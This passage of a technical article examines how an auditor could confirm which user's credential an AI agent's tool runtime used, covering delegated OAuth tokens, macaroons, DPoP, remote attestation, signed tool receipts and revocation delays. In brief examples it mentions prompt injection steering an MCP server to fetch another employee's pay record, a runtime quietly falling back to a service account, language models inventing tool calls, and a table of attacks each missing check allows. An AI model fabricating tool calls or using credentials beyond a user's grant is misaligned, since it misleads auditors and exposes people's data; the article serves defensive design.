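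*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the agent to this design, with an actor field that identifies the agent performing the action and a subject field that identifies the principal. Payroll's log could then include both Alice and the assistant, even after several internal hops. This would help with the issuance claim and make the log easier to interpret, if each service uses the transaction token to decide access. A service that records the token but logs in to the database with its own account has the same problem as the MCP server described above.

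### Tokens that can only become narrower

When the runtime asks an authorization server for a new token, the server's rules decide how much access the token gives, and Okta's test showed that those rules can grant too much. With attenuating tokens, the runtime doesn't need to ask the server, because anyone who holds a token can add restrictions to it but can't remove them.

Macaroons, a design from 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function *H* that takes a secret key as well as some data. The issuer has a secret key *k* and starts with an identifier *n*. Each restriction *r* adds a step:

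- *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *n*)
- *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁)
- *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *r*₂)

The token consists of *n*, the restrictions so far and the latest value of *s*. If *r*₁ is "read payroll records", the MCP client can add "employee 4417 only" as *r*₂ and give the MCP server only the new token. The server can't work backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁, so it can't remove *r*₂. If the payroll service has *k*, it recomputes *s*₂ and checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

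This protects the second hop well. If a prompt injection leads the MCP server to request Bob's record with that token, the payroll service will reject the request. However, the original token still works for whoever kept it, and the restrictions don't apply to a service account that the MCP server holds separately. Any holder could have added a restriction, so it is also poor evidence of who did. Attenuation therefore limits what a credential could do, but an auditor still needs a record of the user and agent.

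### Standards and drafts in late 2026

The IETF publishes its finished specifications as RFCs. Before that, a working group may adopt a draft and develop it. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which the IETF does not endorse, and every draft expires after six months unless someone updates it.

| Mechanism | Status | What it would add to Alice's call |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Published standard (RFC 8693) | A token with Alice as subject and, optionally, the assistant as actor |
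| Mutual TLS tokens | Published standard (RFC 8705) | A link between the token and a client certificate |
| DPoP | Published standard (RFC 9449) | A signature with each request |
| MCP authorization | The MCP project's own specification, 28 July 2026 | A token restricted to one MCP server |
| ID-JAG | Adopted draft, version of 21 May 2026 | Alice's identity at an outside vendor |
| Transaction tokens | Adopted draft, version of 30 July 2026 | Alice's identity across internal services |
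| Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft, May 2026 | The assistant's identity across internal services |
| Actor profile | Individual draft, April 2026 | A consistent way to represent the assistant in different tokens |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft, June 2026 | Rules for checking the list of earlier actors |
| Macaroons | Research design | Restrictions that later holders can't remove |

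The adopted drafts are fairly far along. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues has its working group's consensus, and the group planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. The draft by Parecki and colleagues builds on a more general protocol for carrying identity between organisations. The steering group had approved that protocol by June and it was awaiting publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), an individual draft about working implementations. The proposals that deal most directly with agents are the least settled. Raut's draft was due to expire on 23 November, and McGuinness's actor profile on 1 November.

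For now, a company that wants its payroll tokens to identify both Alice and the assistant can use token exchange, which has a field for each. The company and its payroll provider will have to agree on what the actor field means and who checks it.

### What each party can conclude from a token

Tokens are strongest as evidence for the issuance claim. Anyone who has Alice's token and trusts the authorization server's public key can confirm that the server issued it for Alice, for this audience and with these permissions. If the token has an actor field, they can also confirm which agent it was issued for. But they cannot confirm the whole claim from the token alone, because its scope may exceed what Alice herself can do, as in Okta's test, and she may have withdrawn her permission since the server signed it.

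When the payroll service receives a bearer token, it can verify that the sender had a copy. With mutual TLS, or with DPoP and a fresh nonce, it can also verify that the sender could use the private key bound to the token. An auditor can check a saved DPoP signature later, but has to rely on the payroll service's records to show when the service issued the nonce.

Only the payroll service can check the use claim directly. These tokens all provide little evidence of approval. The example token would let the assistant read Alice's pay any number of times until the token expired, whether or not she had asked.

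None of the checks in this section examines the runtime's code. Suppose the company installs a new version with the old version's settings and keys, but the new version retries with the service account whenever Alice's token fails. It logs in to the authorization server with the same secret, so it gets tokens with the same actor name, and it signs its DPoP proofs with the same key. The payroll service would accept its requests as before, because "hr-assistant" names a registration that any software with the right secret can use.

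Keeping the private key in a hardware module makes it harder to copy but doesn't identify the software that uses it. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who runs code inside the client can still have the module sign new proofs while the client is online. A company could instead bind Alice's token to a key that exists only inside a TEE running a known version of the runtime. The payroll service couldn't tell this from the key hash in the token, so it would need separate evidence from the hardware showing where the key is and what code can use it.

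## Remote attestation: what the hardware signs and what it leaves out

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, sets out the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to release a record.

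One of their use cases resembles Alice's: a machine asks for confidential data, such as employees' pay, and the data's holder checks the machine's state before releasing it. If the company moved its tool runtime into a TEE, the rented server would be the attester. The relying party could be the payroll service, the authorization server that issues Alice's token, or an auditor. One organisation can have several roles, so the payroll service might also be the verifier.

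### From loading the code to a decision

SEV-SNP is a technology from the chip maker AMD that protects a whole virtual machine, meaning a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. Under AMD's specification, attesting the company's tool runtime could go like this:

1. The hypervisor, which is the cloud operator's software for running virtual machines, loads the runtime's starting image into protected memory.
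2. AMD's firmware hashes the contents as they go in. The finished hash is the measurement, and the firmware stores it before the virtual machine starts.
3. The payroll service sends a nonce.
4. The runtime asks the firmware for an attestation report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, known as report data. In this case it supplies a hash of the nonce. The firmware combines these bytes with the measurement, the firmware version and the machine's security settings, and signs the result, usually with a key unique to that chip.
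5. The payroll service checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to AMD.
6. It compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash it expects from a version of the runtime that it has approved.
7. It applies its policy. It might refuse a machine that allows debugging or has outdated firmware, and then decide whether a runtime in an acceptable state may have the record.

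The comparison in step 6 can detect a code substitution that the tokens would not reveal. If the company installed new code that retries with the service account, the measurement would no longer match, even if the new version had the old version's keys.

A matching measurement isn't enough to decide whether the runtime should have access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. To tell them apart, it needs something specific to the device or its user, such as a public key. Likewise, if a vendor sells the same tool runtime to fifty companies, all fifty could produce the same measurement, and the payroll service would still have to work out which company employs Alice.

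The nonce shows that the firmware signed the report after the payroll service sent its challenge. But the firmware calculated the measurement in the report at launch, which may have been weeks earlier. If an attacker has since taken control of the runtime through a bug, the measurement will still be the same.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the checking of evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier, then presents the signed result to relying parties. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which documents an encrypted service for running AI models, has an example of each. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and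 issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The passport model would be easier for the payroll service, which could check one kind of token without interpreting each chip maker's reports, but it would have to trust another company's judgement.

### A standard container for the evidence

Each chip maker has its own report format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a standard by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), provides a common container for evidence from an attester and for results from a verifier. It can use the same signed JSON format as many OAuth tokens. A verifier's result for the tool runtime might contain these fields:

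```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Zt0cW3xLrV9aKe",
  "swname": "company-tool-runtime",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measres": [["launch", [["image", "success"]]]]
}
```

The payroll service could tell from this token that debugging had been off since the machine started and that the measured image matched its reference value. Another standard, by Frost, Fossati and colleagues (2026), adds a common way to describe each measured component in such a token.

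The result looks much like Alice's OAuth token, but it describes an entity such as a chip, a phone, a process or an app. Lundblade and colleagues say that the "entity" in the standard's name is never a person or an organisation. Manufacturers set up attestation signing keys for particular devices, whereas users and service operators set up their own authentication keys.

The standard allows extra fields, so the company could add one containing "alice". The signature would then cover her name, but the payroll service would still need to know which component wrote it and how that component learned who made the request. If the tool runtime supplied the name, the field would be the runtime's own report of which user it was serving.

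### What each platform measures

Cryptographers often model attestation as a signature over a program's output and some metadata. *AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss), a formal model of TEEs, leaves the contents of the signature unspecified because real TEEs differ in what they attest to. The choice of platform therefore affects how much of the company's runtime an auditor can identify.

| Platform | What it covers | Launch measurement | Other values in the evidence |
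|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application, called an enclave | The enclave's initial code and data | 64 bytes of report data; on newer versions, a 64-byte configuration value |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The machine's initial contents | 64 bytes of report data; four registers that software can extend while running; three fields for configuration and owner |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory | 64 bytes of report data; 32 bytes that the hypervisor sets at launch |
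| AWS Nitro Enclaves | An isolated virtual machine attached to a parent server | The image file, kernel and applications | Custom data from the enclave; hashes of the parent server's role and ID, and of the image's signing certificate |
| TPM | A computer's boot sequence | A series of hashes, from firmware to operating system | Registers for the operating system to use |

SGX has the narrowest boundary of the TEEs that *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys for use with agents. The paper describes TDX and SEV-SNP as better suited to running a complete agent service, though they require trusting more code. The company could use an SGX enclave for only the part of its runtime that holds Alice's token. An auditor would then have much less code to read, but the measurement would not cover the software that tells the enclave which requests to make.

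On a virtual machine, whether the attestation covers the tool runtime depends on how the runtime is loaded. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, which documents a product for running software containers in protected machines, lists the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line as covered by the launch measurement. If the measured software then downloads the newest tool runtime from the company, the company can replace the runtime without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the measured software has to check the download against a fixed hash.

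The SEV-SNP measurement doesn't cover even all of the launch data. The hypervisor provides a page that describes the processor's features, and *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, notes that the firmware checks this page but doesn't measure it.

With Nitro Enclaves, the cloud provider AWS's own hypervisor instead measures the enclave and signs the evidence. This is good evidence of what a customer is running but weaker evidence about AWS itself, because an auditor who wants protection from the cloud operator would be relying on that operator's system.

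A TPM is a security chip that stores measurements, but as Birkholz and colleagues explain, another component has to collect them and pass them to it. During startup, each stage measures the next one before running it, and the verifier has to trust the first stage. A TPM alone doesn't stop the operator of an ordinary server from reading Alice's token in memory. The verifier also has to know what each register contains. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the registers for core firmware hold constant values so that AWS can update its early boot code. Comparing those values therefore doesn't reveal which version is running.

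Graphics processors (GPUs) matter here only if the language model runs in the same protected deployment. NVIDIA's H100 extends protection to GPU memory, and Cohere's service attests the GPU's firmware and driver along with the main processor. This would hide Alice's question and the model's tool call from the cloud operator. The tool runtime normally attaches her credential on the main processor, so attesting the GPU adds little evidence about whose credential the call used. Forough and colleagues warn more generally that protecting one component does not protect the rest of an agent's pipeline.

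### From a measurement to readable source

An SEV-SNP report contains a 48-byte measurement. Without a reference value, the auditor can use it only to check whether two machines started with the same contents. If the company supplies only the reference value, the auditor can confirm that the server runs what the company approved, but can't tell whether that code retries with the service account.

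A reproducible build lets an auditor link the measurement to source code. The company publishes source code and build instructions that produce exactly the same image every time. The auditor reads the source, builds the image, calculates the expected measurement and compares it with the one in the attestation report. If they match, the hypervisor loaded the code that the auditor read.

Few customers will do this themselves, so they need some assurance that they all see the same reference values. A transparency log is a public record of releases in which later changes are detectable. Cohere publishes its expected measurements as signed releases, and for AMD machines the customer's software installs a release only after checking a signature that ties it to a public log. If the company did the same, it would be harder to give one auditor a special release without leaving a trace. Somebody would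 still have to read the code, because the log wouldn't show whether it was any good.

Cohere says its code is open and reproducible, so customers don't have to take its word for what is running. This is a strong design, but its value depends on someone independent rebuilding the image. Cohere also acknowledges that customers have to trust whatever runs inside the TEE, because it can see their data. Similarly, the company's runtime could see Alice's token and would have to be trusted with it.

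Some verifiers check who signed an enclave image instead of requiring an exact image. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes a register that holds a hash of the signing certificate, and recommends it for policies that need to keep working after software updates. But checking only the certificate would undo the benefit of step 6 above. The company would sign both the version that stops when Alice's token expires and the version that retries with the service account, so the policy would accept either.

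### Why Alice and Bob get the same measurement

Suppose an auditor has done all of this and has a genuine report, a matching measurement and source code to read. The measurement still doesn't identify the person whose credentials the runtime used. The argument has four premises:

1. The launch measurement depends only on what the hypervisor loads before the code starts. On SEV-SNP, the firmware completes the hash at the end of the launch sequence, and the virtual machine can run only after that.
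2. A user's credential normally arrives later, as input. The runtime may have started on Monday, while Alice signs in on Thursday and Bob on Friday.
3. The launch measurement is therefore the same whether the runtime is using Alice's token, Bob's token or the service account.
4. The hardware fills in the report's other standard fields, such as firmware version and security settings, without reference to the credential.

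These fields identify the code and the platform, and the same code can serve any number of principals. A verifier that checks only these fields must therefore return the same result for Alice's call and Bob's.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s* and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The attestation contains the program's measurement *m* and a value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), neither of which includes *s*.

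Now let *f* be the company's tool runtime, *x* Alice's request for her November pay and *s* the credential. The payroll service returns the same record for her token and for the service account, so *r* is the same in both cases, and so are *m* and *d*. The attestation can correctly tie Alice's request to her record and to the approved code without showing which credential retrieved the record.

Jin and colleagues built a system that lets a developer show that a public safety filter checked an agent's reply without revealing the agent. The hardware measures the filter and the program around it. By design, the developer loads the private agent afterwards, so loading a different one would not change the measurement. In their tests, verification caught all ten changes to the filter's code and all 200 changes to the attestation or the reply. They warn that a flaw in the measured program could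 let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter. A tool runtime that accepts plug-ins or scripts after launch would carry the same risk.

### Three ways to bring the credential in

The runtime could put a hash of Alice's token in the attestation report's 64-byte report data field. According to AMD, a valid signature proves that this data came from the virtual machine that the report describes. If the host requests the report instead, the firmware fills the field with zeros. But the firmware doesn't interpret the data, so the runtime could include the hash of Alice's token and then send the request under the service account. Whether the hash shows which credentials were used depends on what the measured code does before and after writing it.

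**A runtime measurement register.** On Intel TDX, software can add to four registers while the machine runs. enclaive's *Attestation Report*, documentation from a confidential-computing company, gives the rule, in which ‖ joins two pieces of data:

*R*ₙₑw = SHA384(*R*ₒₗd ‖ *value*)

The runtime could add a hash of each token when it arrives. If Alice's token came first and Bob's second, the register would go through these values:

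- *R*₁ = SHA384(*R*₀ ‖ SHA384(Alice's token))
- *R*₂ = SHA384(*R*₁ ‖ SHA384(Bob's token))

Software can't remove an entry without restarting the machine, so the runtime couldn't later hide a token it had recorded. But it could fail to record one, such as the service account's key. To check the register, the verifier would also need every added value in order, which could be a long list for a runtime that serves several hundred people. And the register would show which tokens had arrived, but not which one the runtime used for a particular call.

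**Reasoning about the code.** Suppose the source shows that the runtime starts with no credentials, accepts one only as part of a user's request, uses it for that request, then deletes it, and has no other way to load credentials. An auditor who has verified the measurement could conclude that any request the runtime made for Alice used the token that came with hers, even though no report mentions that token. This is the most useful of the three for the exclusivity claim because it can rule out a second credential, not just record the first. It also takes the most work, and a mistake in reading the code would undermine the conclusion for every call. Forough and colleagues make the related point that attestation evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it.

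Reading the code may not be enough to tell how it behaves if that depends on settings. One image could contain code to either stop or retry with the service account when a token expires, with a settings file supplied after launch determining which it does. The measurement would be the same in both cases.

### Can't the configuration be measured too?

A setting like the one that switches on the retry can and should be included in the attestation evidence. The company could include the settings file in the measured image, or put its hash in one of the fields the platforms provide for this purpose. In Edgeless Systems' product, a hash of the security policy goes into SEV-SNP's host data, which the hypervisor supplies at launch and the firmware copies into every report. Fortanix (2018), a security company, described an addition to SGX with a 64-byte configuration value that affects an enclave's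 attested identity. With the settings in the evidence, an auditor could tell whether the company had switched on the retry.

Some of these fields identify a principal, which is either the company or its software. Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists a 48-byte TDX field typically used for an ID of the virtual machine's owner. SEV-SNP can include the hash of a key with which the owner approved the launch. Nitro Enclaves come closest to attesting a credential, with a hash of the access role that the customer attaches to the parent server. An auditor could use this hash to confirm that the parent had the payroll team's role. But that role is a service account, and the hash doesn't show whether the enclave used it for Alice's request.

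Putting Alice's token in the launch image so that the evidence identifies her in the same way would be a mistake on SEV-SNP, because the hypervisor loads the initial memory in plain text and the cloud operator could copy the token. This is why credentials usually arrive after launch, from a verifier that checks the attestation first and releases secrets only to code it has approved.

A hash avoids this exposure. The company could start a separate virtual machine for each employee and put a hash of that employee's public key in the machine's configuration field. Alice's and Bob's machines would then produce different evidence from launch. The second premise of the argument above would no longer hold in full, so the argument describes how people normally deploy these systems, not a limit of the hardware.

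The design would be expensive if each employee needed their own server. The Nitro setup that Jin and colleagues tested ran on a server costing $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the small ordinary server they used for comparison. At that price, 300 servers would cost $57.60 an hour. The company could reduce the bill by sharing hardware or starting each machine only when its user needed it.

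Even then, the evidence would depend on what the measured code does. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor sets the host data, so the cloud operator could start Bob's machine with the hash of Alice's key. The measured code would have to read the host data and reject any token not bound to the matching key. It would also have to refuse other credentials, because the hardware doesn't stop a runtime launched for Alice from later accepting the service account's key.

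## Binding a user's credential to attested code

One virtual machine can serve several employees if the company ties each employee's token to a private key that only the attested runtime holds. The machine can then use the tokens to distinguish Alice from Bob. The attestation report, Alice's delegated token and the proof of possession must all refer to the same key.

### The protocol for Alice's call

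Suppose the company's tool runtime runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, with its code and settings in the measured image. The strongest arrangement that existing parts allow would go like this, where SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte result:

1. When the runtime starts, it creates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key in protected memory. It computes *H*, the SHA-256 hash of the public key in the format that DPoP uses.
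2. The runtime asks the authorization server for a nonce *n*. The server replies with 32 random bytes and notes the time.
3. The runtime asks the firmware for an attestation report and fills the 64 bytes of report data with *H* ‖ *n*.
4. The runtime sends the server the report, the public key and a signature made with the private key. The server checks the hardware's signature, the measurement, the debug setting and the firmware version. It also hashes the public key itself and compares both halves of the report data with what it expects. If everything matches, it records *H* as the key of an approved runtime for the next 24 hours.
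5. Alice signs in to the assistant over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The runtime asks the server to exchange evidence of her sign-in for a payroll token, and signs this request with the same private key. The server checks the sign-in, Alice's grant, her own access to payroll data and its record for *H*. It then issues a token that is valid for 5 minutes, with the fields of the earlier example and a confirmation field (`cnf`) that contains *H*.
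6. The runtime requests Alice's record with the token and a DPoP proof, which includes a nonce from the payroll service and a hash of the token. The payroll service checks the proof, confirms that the key in it hashes to *H*, and returns the record.
7. The runtime signs a call receipt for the request.

Parts of this exist in working systems. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents in protected virtual machines. Its attestation service fills the report data with a nonce from the user, a hash of a public key and a hash of the GPU's own report. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes the closest published design to the whole sequence, combining attested hardware keys, DPoP tokens and signed records of each action. Ganesan has not yet fully implemented it.

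Leaving out a check has different consequences at each step:

| Missing check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The hardware's signature on the report | Write a report in ordinary software, with any measurement |
| The measurement | Run a version that retries with the service account, in a genuine TEE |
| The debug setting | Read the private key out of an approved runtime's memory, as the cloud operator |
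| *H* in the report data | Take a genuine report from an approved runtime and register an outside key with it |
| *n* in the report data | Register a key with an old report, perhaps after extracting that key from the machine |
| Alice's own access | Get a token that names Alice but reads everyone's pay, as in Okta's test |
| *H* in the token | Use a copy of the token from any machine |
| The payroll service's nonce | Sign proofs in advance while in control of the runtime, and use them later |
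| The token hash in the proof | Combine a captured proof with another employee's token |

Ganesan's design also requires a counter that rises with every signature. If someone has copied the key, one of the two copies will eventually send a number that the service has already received, and the service then revokes the credential. This check detects, with little overhead, that a key has left the hardware that was supposed to hold it.

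### What the receipt has to contain

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a receipt for catching language models that invent tool calls. The runtime runs the call and creates the receipt, with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a receipt for a call that never happened. But the receipt has no field for a user or a credential.

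Alice's receipt should therefore also include the address of the payroll service, the status of its reply, and hashes of the token, the DPoP proof and the attestation report. The company should keep the token itself too, because an auditor can't recover Alice's name from a hash. Keeping it adds little risk, since an expired token is of little use to a thief. The input hash should cover the full web address, including the part after the question mark, which the DPoP proof omits.

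The kind of signature determines who can rely on the receipt. *Tool Receipts* uses a keyed hash, which anyone able to check can also create. This is enough to catch the model forging a receipt, but an auditor would need the company's secret key and still could not tell whether the company had forged the receipt itself. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) instead uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check. It also stores receipts in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets someone confirm a receipt is in a large log without reading the whole log.

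The company might still delete a receipt. In Ganesan's design, the receipts form a hash chain, and each signed request carries the latest hash to the service being called. The payroll service would then hold evidence of earlier receipts, and deleting one later would cause a mismatch. The hash chain can't reveal a call for which the runtime never wrote a receipt.

### When the use claim follows

The payroll service already knows whether it accepted Alice's token. Attestation helps an auditor who has the receipt and the messages behind it but cannot see the payroll service's log. For that auditor, the use claim follows if these premises hold:

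- **Sound hardware.** The TEE keeps its memory private, and nobody can forge its reports.
- **Known source.** The auditor has read the source code, built it and obtained the same measurement.
- **Unexportable key.** The code creates the private key inside the TEE, from random numbers that outsiders can't predict, and never releases it.
- **A fresh report.** The report contains a nonce that the authorization server had just chosen.
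- **Honest issuance.** The server issues a token for Alice only after she has signed in and granted access, and binds it only to a key it has checked.
- **Separate sessions.** The code never uses one person's token for another person's request.

If the hardware is sound and the report is fresh, the measured code was running and put *H* in the report. That code never releases the private key, so it must also have signed the receipt. Its source shows that it writes a successful receipt only after the payroll service has replied, over a connection whose certificate the code has checked. The payroll service must therefore have accepted the token in the receipt. If the issuer is honest, that token is Alice's, and if the runtime keeps sessions separate, it used the token for her request.

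The certificate check is easy to overlook. The cloud operator controls the network, so without that check the operator could answer in place of the payroll service. The runtime would then sign a receipt for a request that never reached payroll.

Forough and colleagues list four conventional assumptions for TEEs, about the hardware, the measured code, standard cryptography and the verifier, but none about users. Connecting the attested code to Alice depends on honest credential issuance and separate sessions, which neither the chip maker nor the cloud provider can vouch for.

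An auditor can't take honest issuance for granted in this example because the company runs the authorization server. The company could issue itself a token in Alice's name without changing the runtime. Ganesan's design relies less on the company. A person uses a passkey, a login key kept on their own device, to sign a statement of what the agent may do. The service that the agent calls checks that signature when it registers the agent's credential. Alice's permission would then depend on a key that the company doesn't hold.

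Keeping sessions separate depends on ordinary programming. Giving each session its own attested key would catch some errors, since the payroll service would reject Bob's token if it came with a proof signed by Alice's key. It wouldn't help if the runtime looked up the wrong session and used both Bob's token and his key.

Bugs in the verifier also matter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on attesting the services that route requests to language models, counts both the verifier's software and the code in the enclave among the things that must be correct.

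### Why exclusivity takes more

Even if all of these premises hold, the runtime could still have made a second request under the service account. To rule that out, an auditor needs to know that the attested code controls every outgoing request and every other secret the runtime can reach.

The measured image could include firewall rules that allow outgoing connections only to the authorization server and the payroll service. The encrypted connection to payroll also has to start inside the TEE, because a company proxy that opened it from outside could replace Alice's token or add another credential. Some internal services grant access to any request from a particular network address. The auditor would have to ask about these services too, because a request to one could add data to the answer without using a credential.

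Secrets are harder to list. A service account's key might be in the image, a settings file or an environment variable, and many cloud platforms supply credentials to any program on a machine that requests them from a local address. The runtime's cache might hold an old reply from payroll. The model could even put a key it found in a document into a tool call's arguments.

A secret can also arrive after launch without changing the measurement. Many deployments use a key broker, a service that stores secrets and gives them to approved machines. NVIDIA documents one called Trustee, which by default refuses any client that has not presented valid TEE evidence. But the company's runtime can present valid evidence, so if the broker's policy allowed it, the runtime could start with no secrets, pass every check, and receive the service account's key later. The auditor must therefore confirm that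 the source has no code for requesting such a key, or examine the broker's policy and every secret the broker has released.

A simpler option is to keep the service account out of this runtime. The company could run its overnight reports in a second virtual machine, with a different image and its own key, and block connections between the two machines. The source code of Alice's runtime would then need only one way to obtain a payroll credential, by exchanging evidence of a user's sign-in for it.

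A broker between agents and tools offers a partial alternative. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), every tool call goes through such a broker, which checks a short-lived token tied to the agent's workload and logs the chain of delegation. A compromised agent can then use only its own limited token. Ganesan similarly argues that every action involving a service goes through the authenticator, which has to sign it. Both arguments assume that the agent can't access any other usable credential. If an API key is stored in a file on the same machine, the agent can use it without the broker or the authenticator recording the call.

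Even a sound exclusivity claim would cover only the tool call. The assistant's answer might also include figures retained from an earlier conversation, and the runtime's receipt wouldn't include them.

### How long access lasts after a withdrawal

Suppose the authorization server accepts the runtime's report at 09:00 on 1 December and doesn't require another for 24 hours. At 10:00 it issues Alice a token that expires at 10:05.

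At 10:01 Alice revokes her grant. The server will issue no more payroll tokens for her, but the payroll service checks only signatures and expiry times, so the existing token works for another 4 minutes. If she had revoked the grant just after the server issued the token, the token would have worked for another 5 minutes.

Now suppose that, also at 10:01, the company finds a serious bug in the runtime and withdraws its measurement from the approved list. The server checked the report an hour earlier and goes on issuing tokens to the runtime's key until 09:00 the next day. A token issued just before then is valid until almost 09:05, so the flawed runtime can reach payroll data for another 23 hours and 4 minutes. The worst case would be a withdrawal immediately after the server accepted the report. If *R* is how long the server accepts a report and *T* is how long a token lasts, the longest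 delays are:

- after a revoked grant: *T* = 5 minutes
- after a withdrawn measurement: *R* + *T* = 24 hours and 5 minutes

The longer delay is also more dangerous, because someone exploiting the bug could obtain new tokens for every employee who uses the assistant that day, whereas Alice's revocation concerns one person's data.

| Arrangement | Longest delay after a revoked grant | Longest delay after a withdrawn measurement |
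|---|---|---|
| A report every 24 hours | 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| A new report for each token, with a list of approved measurements that the server updates once a day | 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| A report every 24 hours, and a look at the current list before each token | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| As above, and the payroll service asks the server about each token it receives | Until the next request | Until the next request, if the server also cancels the runtime's tokens |

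If the list is out of date, the server will keep approving the flawed version no matter how often it asks for reports. The simplest improvement is to store the measurement with *H* and compare it with the current list before issuing each token. This needs no new report and cuts the delay from a day to 5 minutes. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes rules for keeping known-good measurements current, limiting the lifetime of access tokens, and letting services check a token's status in real time.

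Ganesan adds a signal from the company's login system that makes the authenticator destroy its keys. This works well for a revoked grant, but the company can't count on it after a withdrawn measurement, because the software that has to delete the keys may itself have the bug.

### Releasing secrets only to attested code

The most widely available piece of this protocol is attestation-gated key release, which brokers such as Trustee provide. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes it for AI models. The model's owner encrypts the model and sets a policy, and the parties register the measurements they expect. When the protected machine requests the decryption key, it must answer a fresh nonce with evidence about its processor, GPU, software and identity.

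Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why the launch measurement was not enough in the company's version of Kubernetes for protected machines. Each attestation covers a whole machine, including the software that starts containers but not the containers themselves, so two different programs on one machine have identical attestations. If the broker relied on the measurement alone, either program could fetch the other's secrets. The product needed a separate identity for each program to put in the report data. The broker then refuses a program that has the right image but the wrong startup arguments. The same check would catch a runtime that the company had started with the retry switched on.

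This method could deliver Alice's token, or even her password, to the attested runtime, and it requires no changes at the payroll service. However, the payroll service would receive an ordinary bearer token. Key release controls who receives a secret from the broker but, unlike binding the token to *H*, it doesn't stop others from using a copy.

Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for the binding in *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms*, an individual IETF draft. The draft defines a field that ties together an attested environment, its public keys and a session identifier.

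### Client attestation in OAuth

OAuth is close to having a standard way to tell an authorization server which software is requesting a token. In the draft *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a copy of an application creates a key pair and sends the public key, with any evidence about itself, to a "client attester", normally the application's own backend. The attester signs a statement containing the application's identifier, the public key and an expiry time. The application sends this statement to the authorization server, along with a fresh signature made with the private key. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft, and the version of 13 October is waiting for its write-up.

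The statement corresponds to a verifier's result in the passport model. Its subject is the application, so it would identify "hr-assistant". Alice would appear only in the token that the server issues afterwards.

For Alice's call, the company would have to choose the combined mode in Looker and colleagues' draft, which requires a single key for both attestation and DPoP. This gives the same result as putting *H* in the report and the token. In normal mode, the application proves that it holds the attested key and may use DPoP separately, with a different key. The server could then authenticate a runtime in a TEE but bind Alice's token to a key on an ordinary disk. The draft also lets a service such as payroll ask for the attestation with each request, so the service doesn't have to rely on the authorization server's check.

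Looker and colleagues deliberately leave the hardware evidence out of scope. They don't specify what the attester has to check, and they warn that everything in its statement is only as reliable as the attester. The draft also allows an application without a backend to act as its own attester. A valid statement therefore doesn't show that a TEE is involved. The authorization server's operator needs to know who the attester is and what it requires. If the attester is the company itself, an auditor will want to see the original attestation report.

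The application can reuse one statement for many requests until it expires, so the expiry time the attester chooses corresponds to *R* in the timing example. The draft's sample statement, which is only an illustration, expires 24 years after its issue date. A company that copied this expiry time could not promptly withdraw a flawed runtime unless the server set its own limit. The draft supports such a limit with an error message that the server can use to request a newer statement.

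The server must by default bind refresh tokens to the same key, so a thief who copied Alice's refresh token from the company's database couldn't use it. But a runtime that creates a new key whenever it restarts would be unable to use its old refresh tokens, and Alice would have to sign in again.

*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) uses "attestation" to mean a signed delegation token that lasts an hour by default and a day at most. The token may include a checksum of the agent's program, but no hardware verifies that checksum.

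### DelegaTEE

Lending credentials through a TEE predates today's agents. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built on Intel SGX that lets one person use another's account without learning the password. The paper demonstrates it with email, PayPal, card payments and ordinary websites. In one example, a conference organiser lets an assistant read only the emails about the conference and reply to them, but not delete anything.

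In the simpler of the two designs, the assistant starts the enclave on their own computer. The organiser connects to it, checks its attestation, and sends it the password and a policy. The assistant then reaches the mail service only through the enclave, which logs in with the password and blocks anything the policy forbids. In the other design, which the prototype follows, a central server runs the enclaves for everyone.

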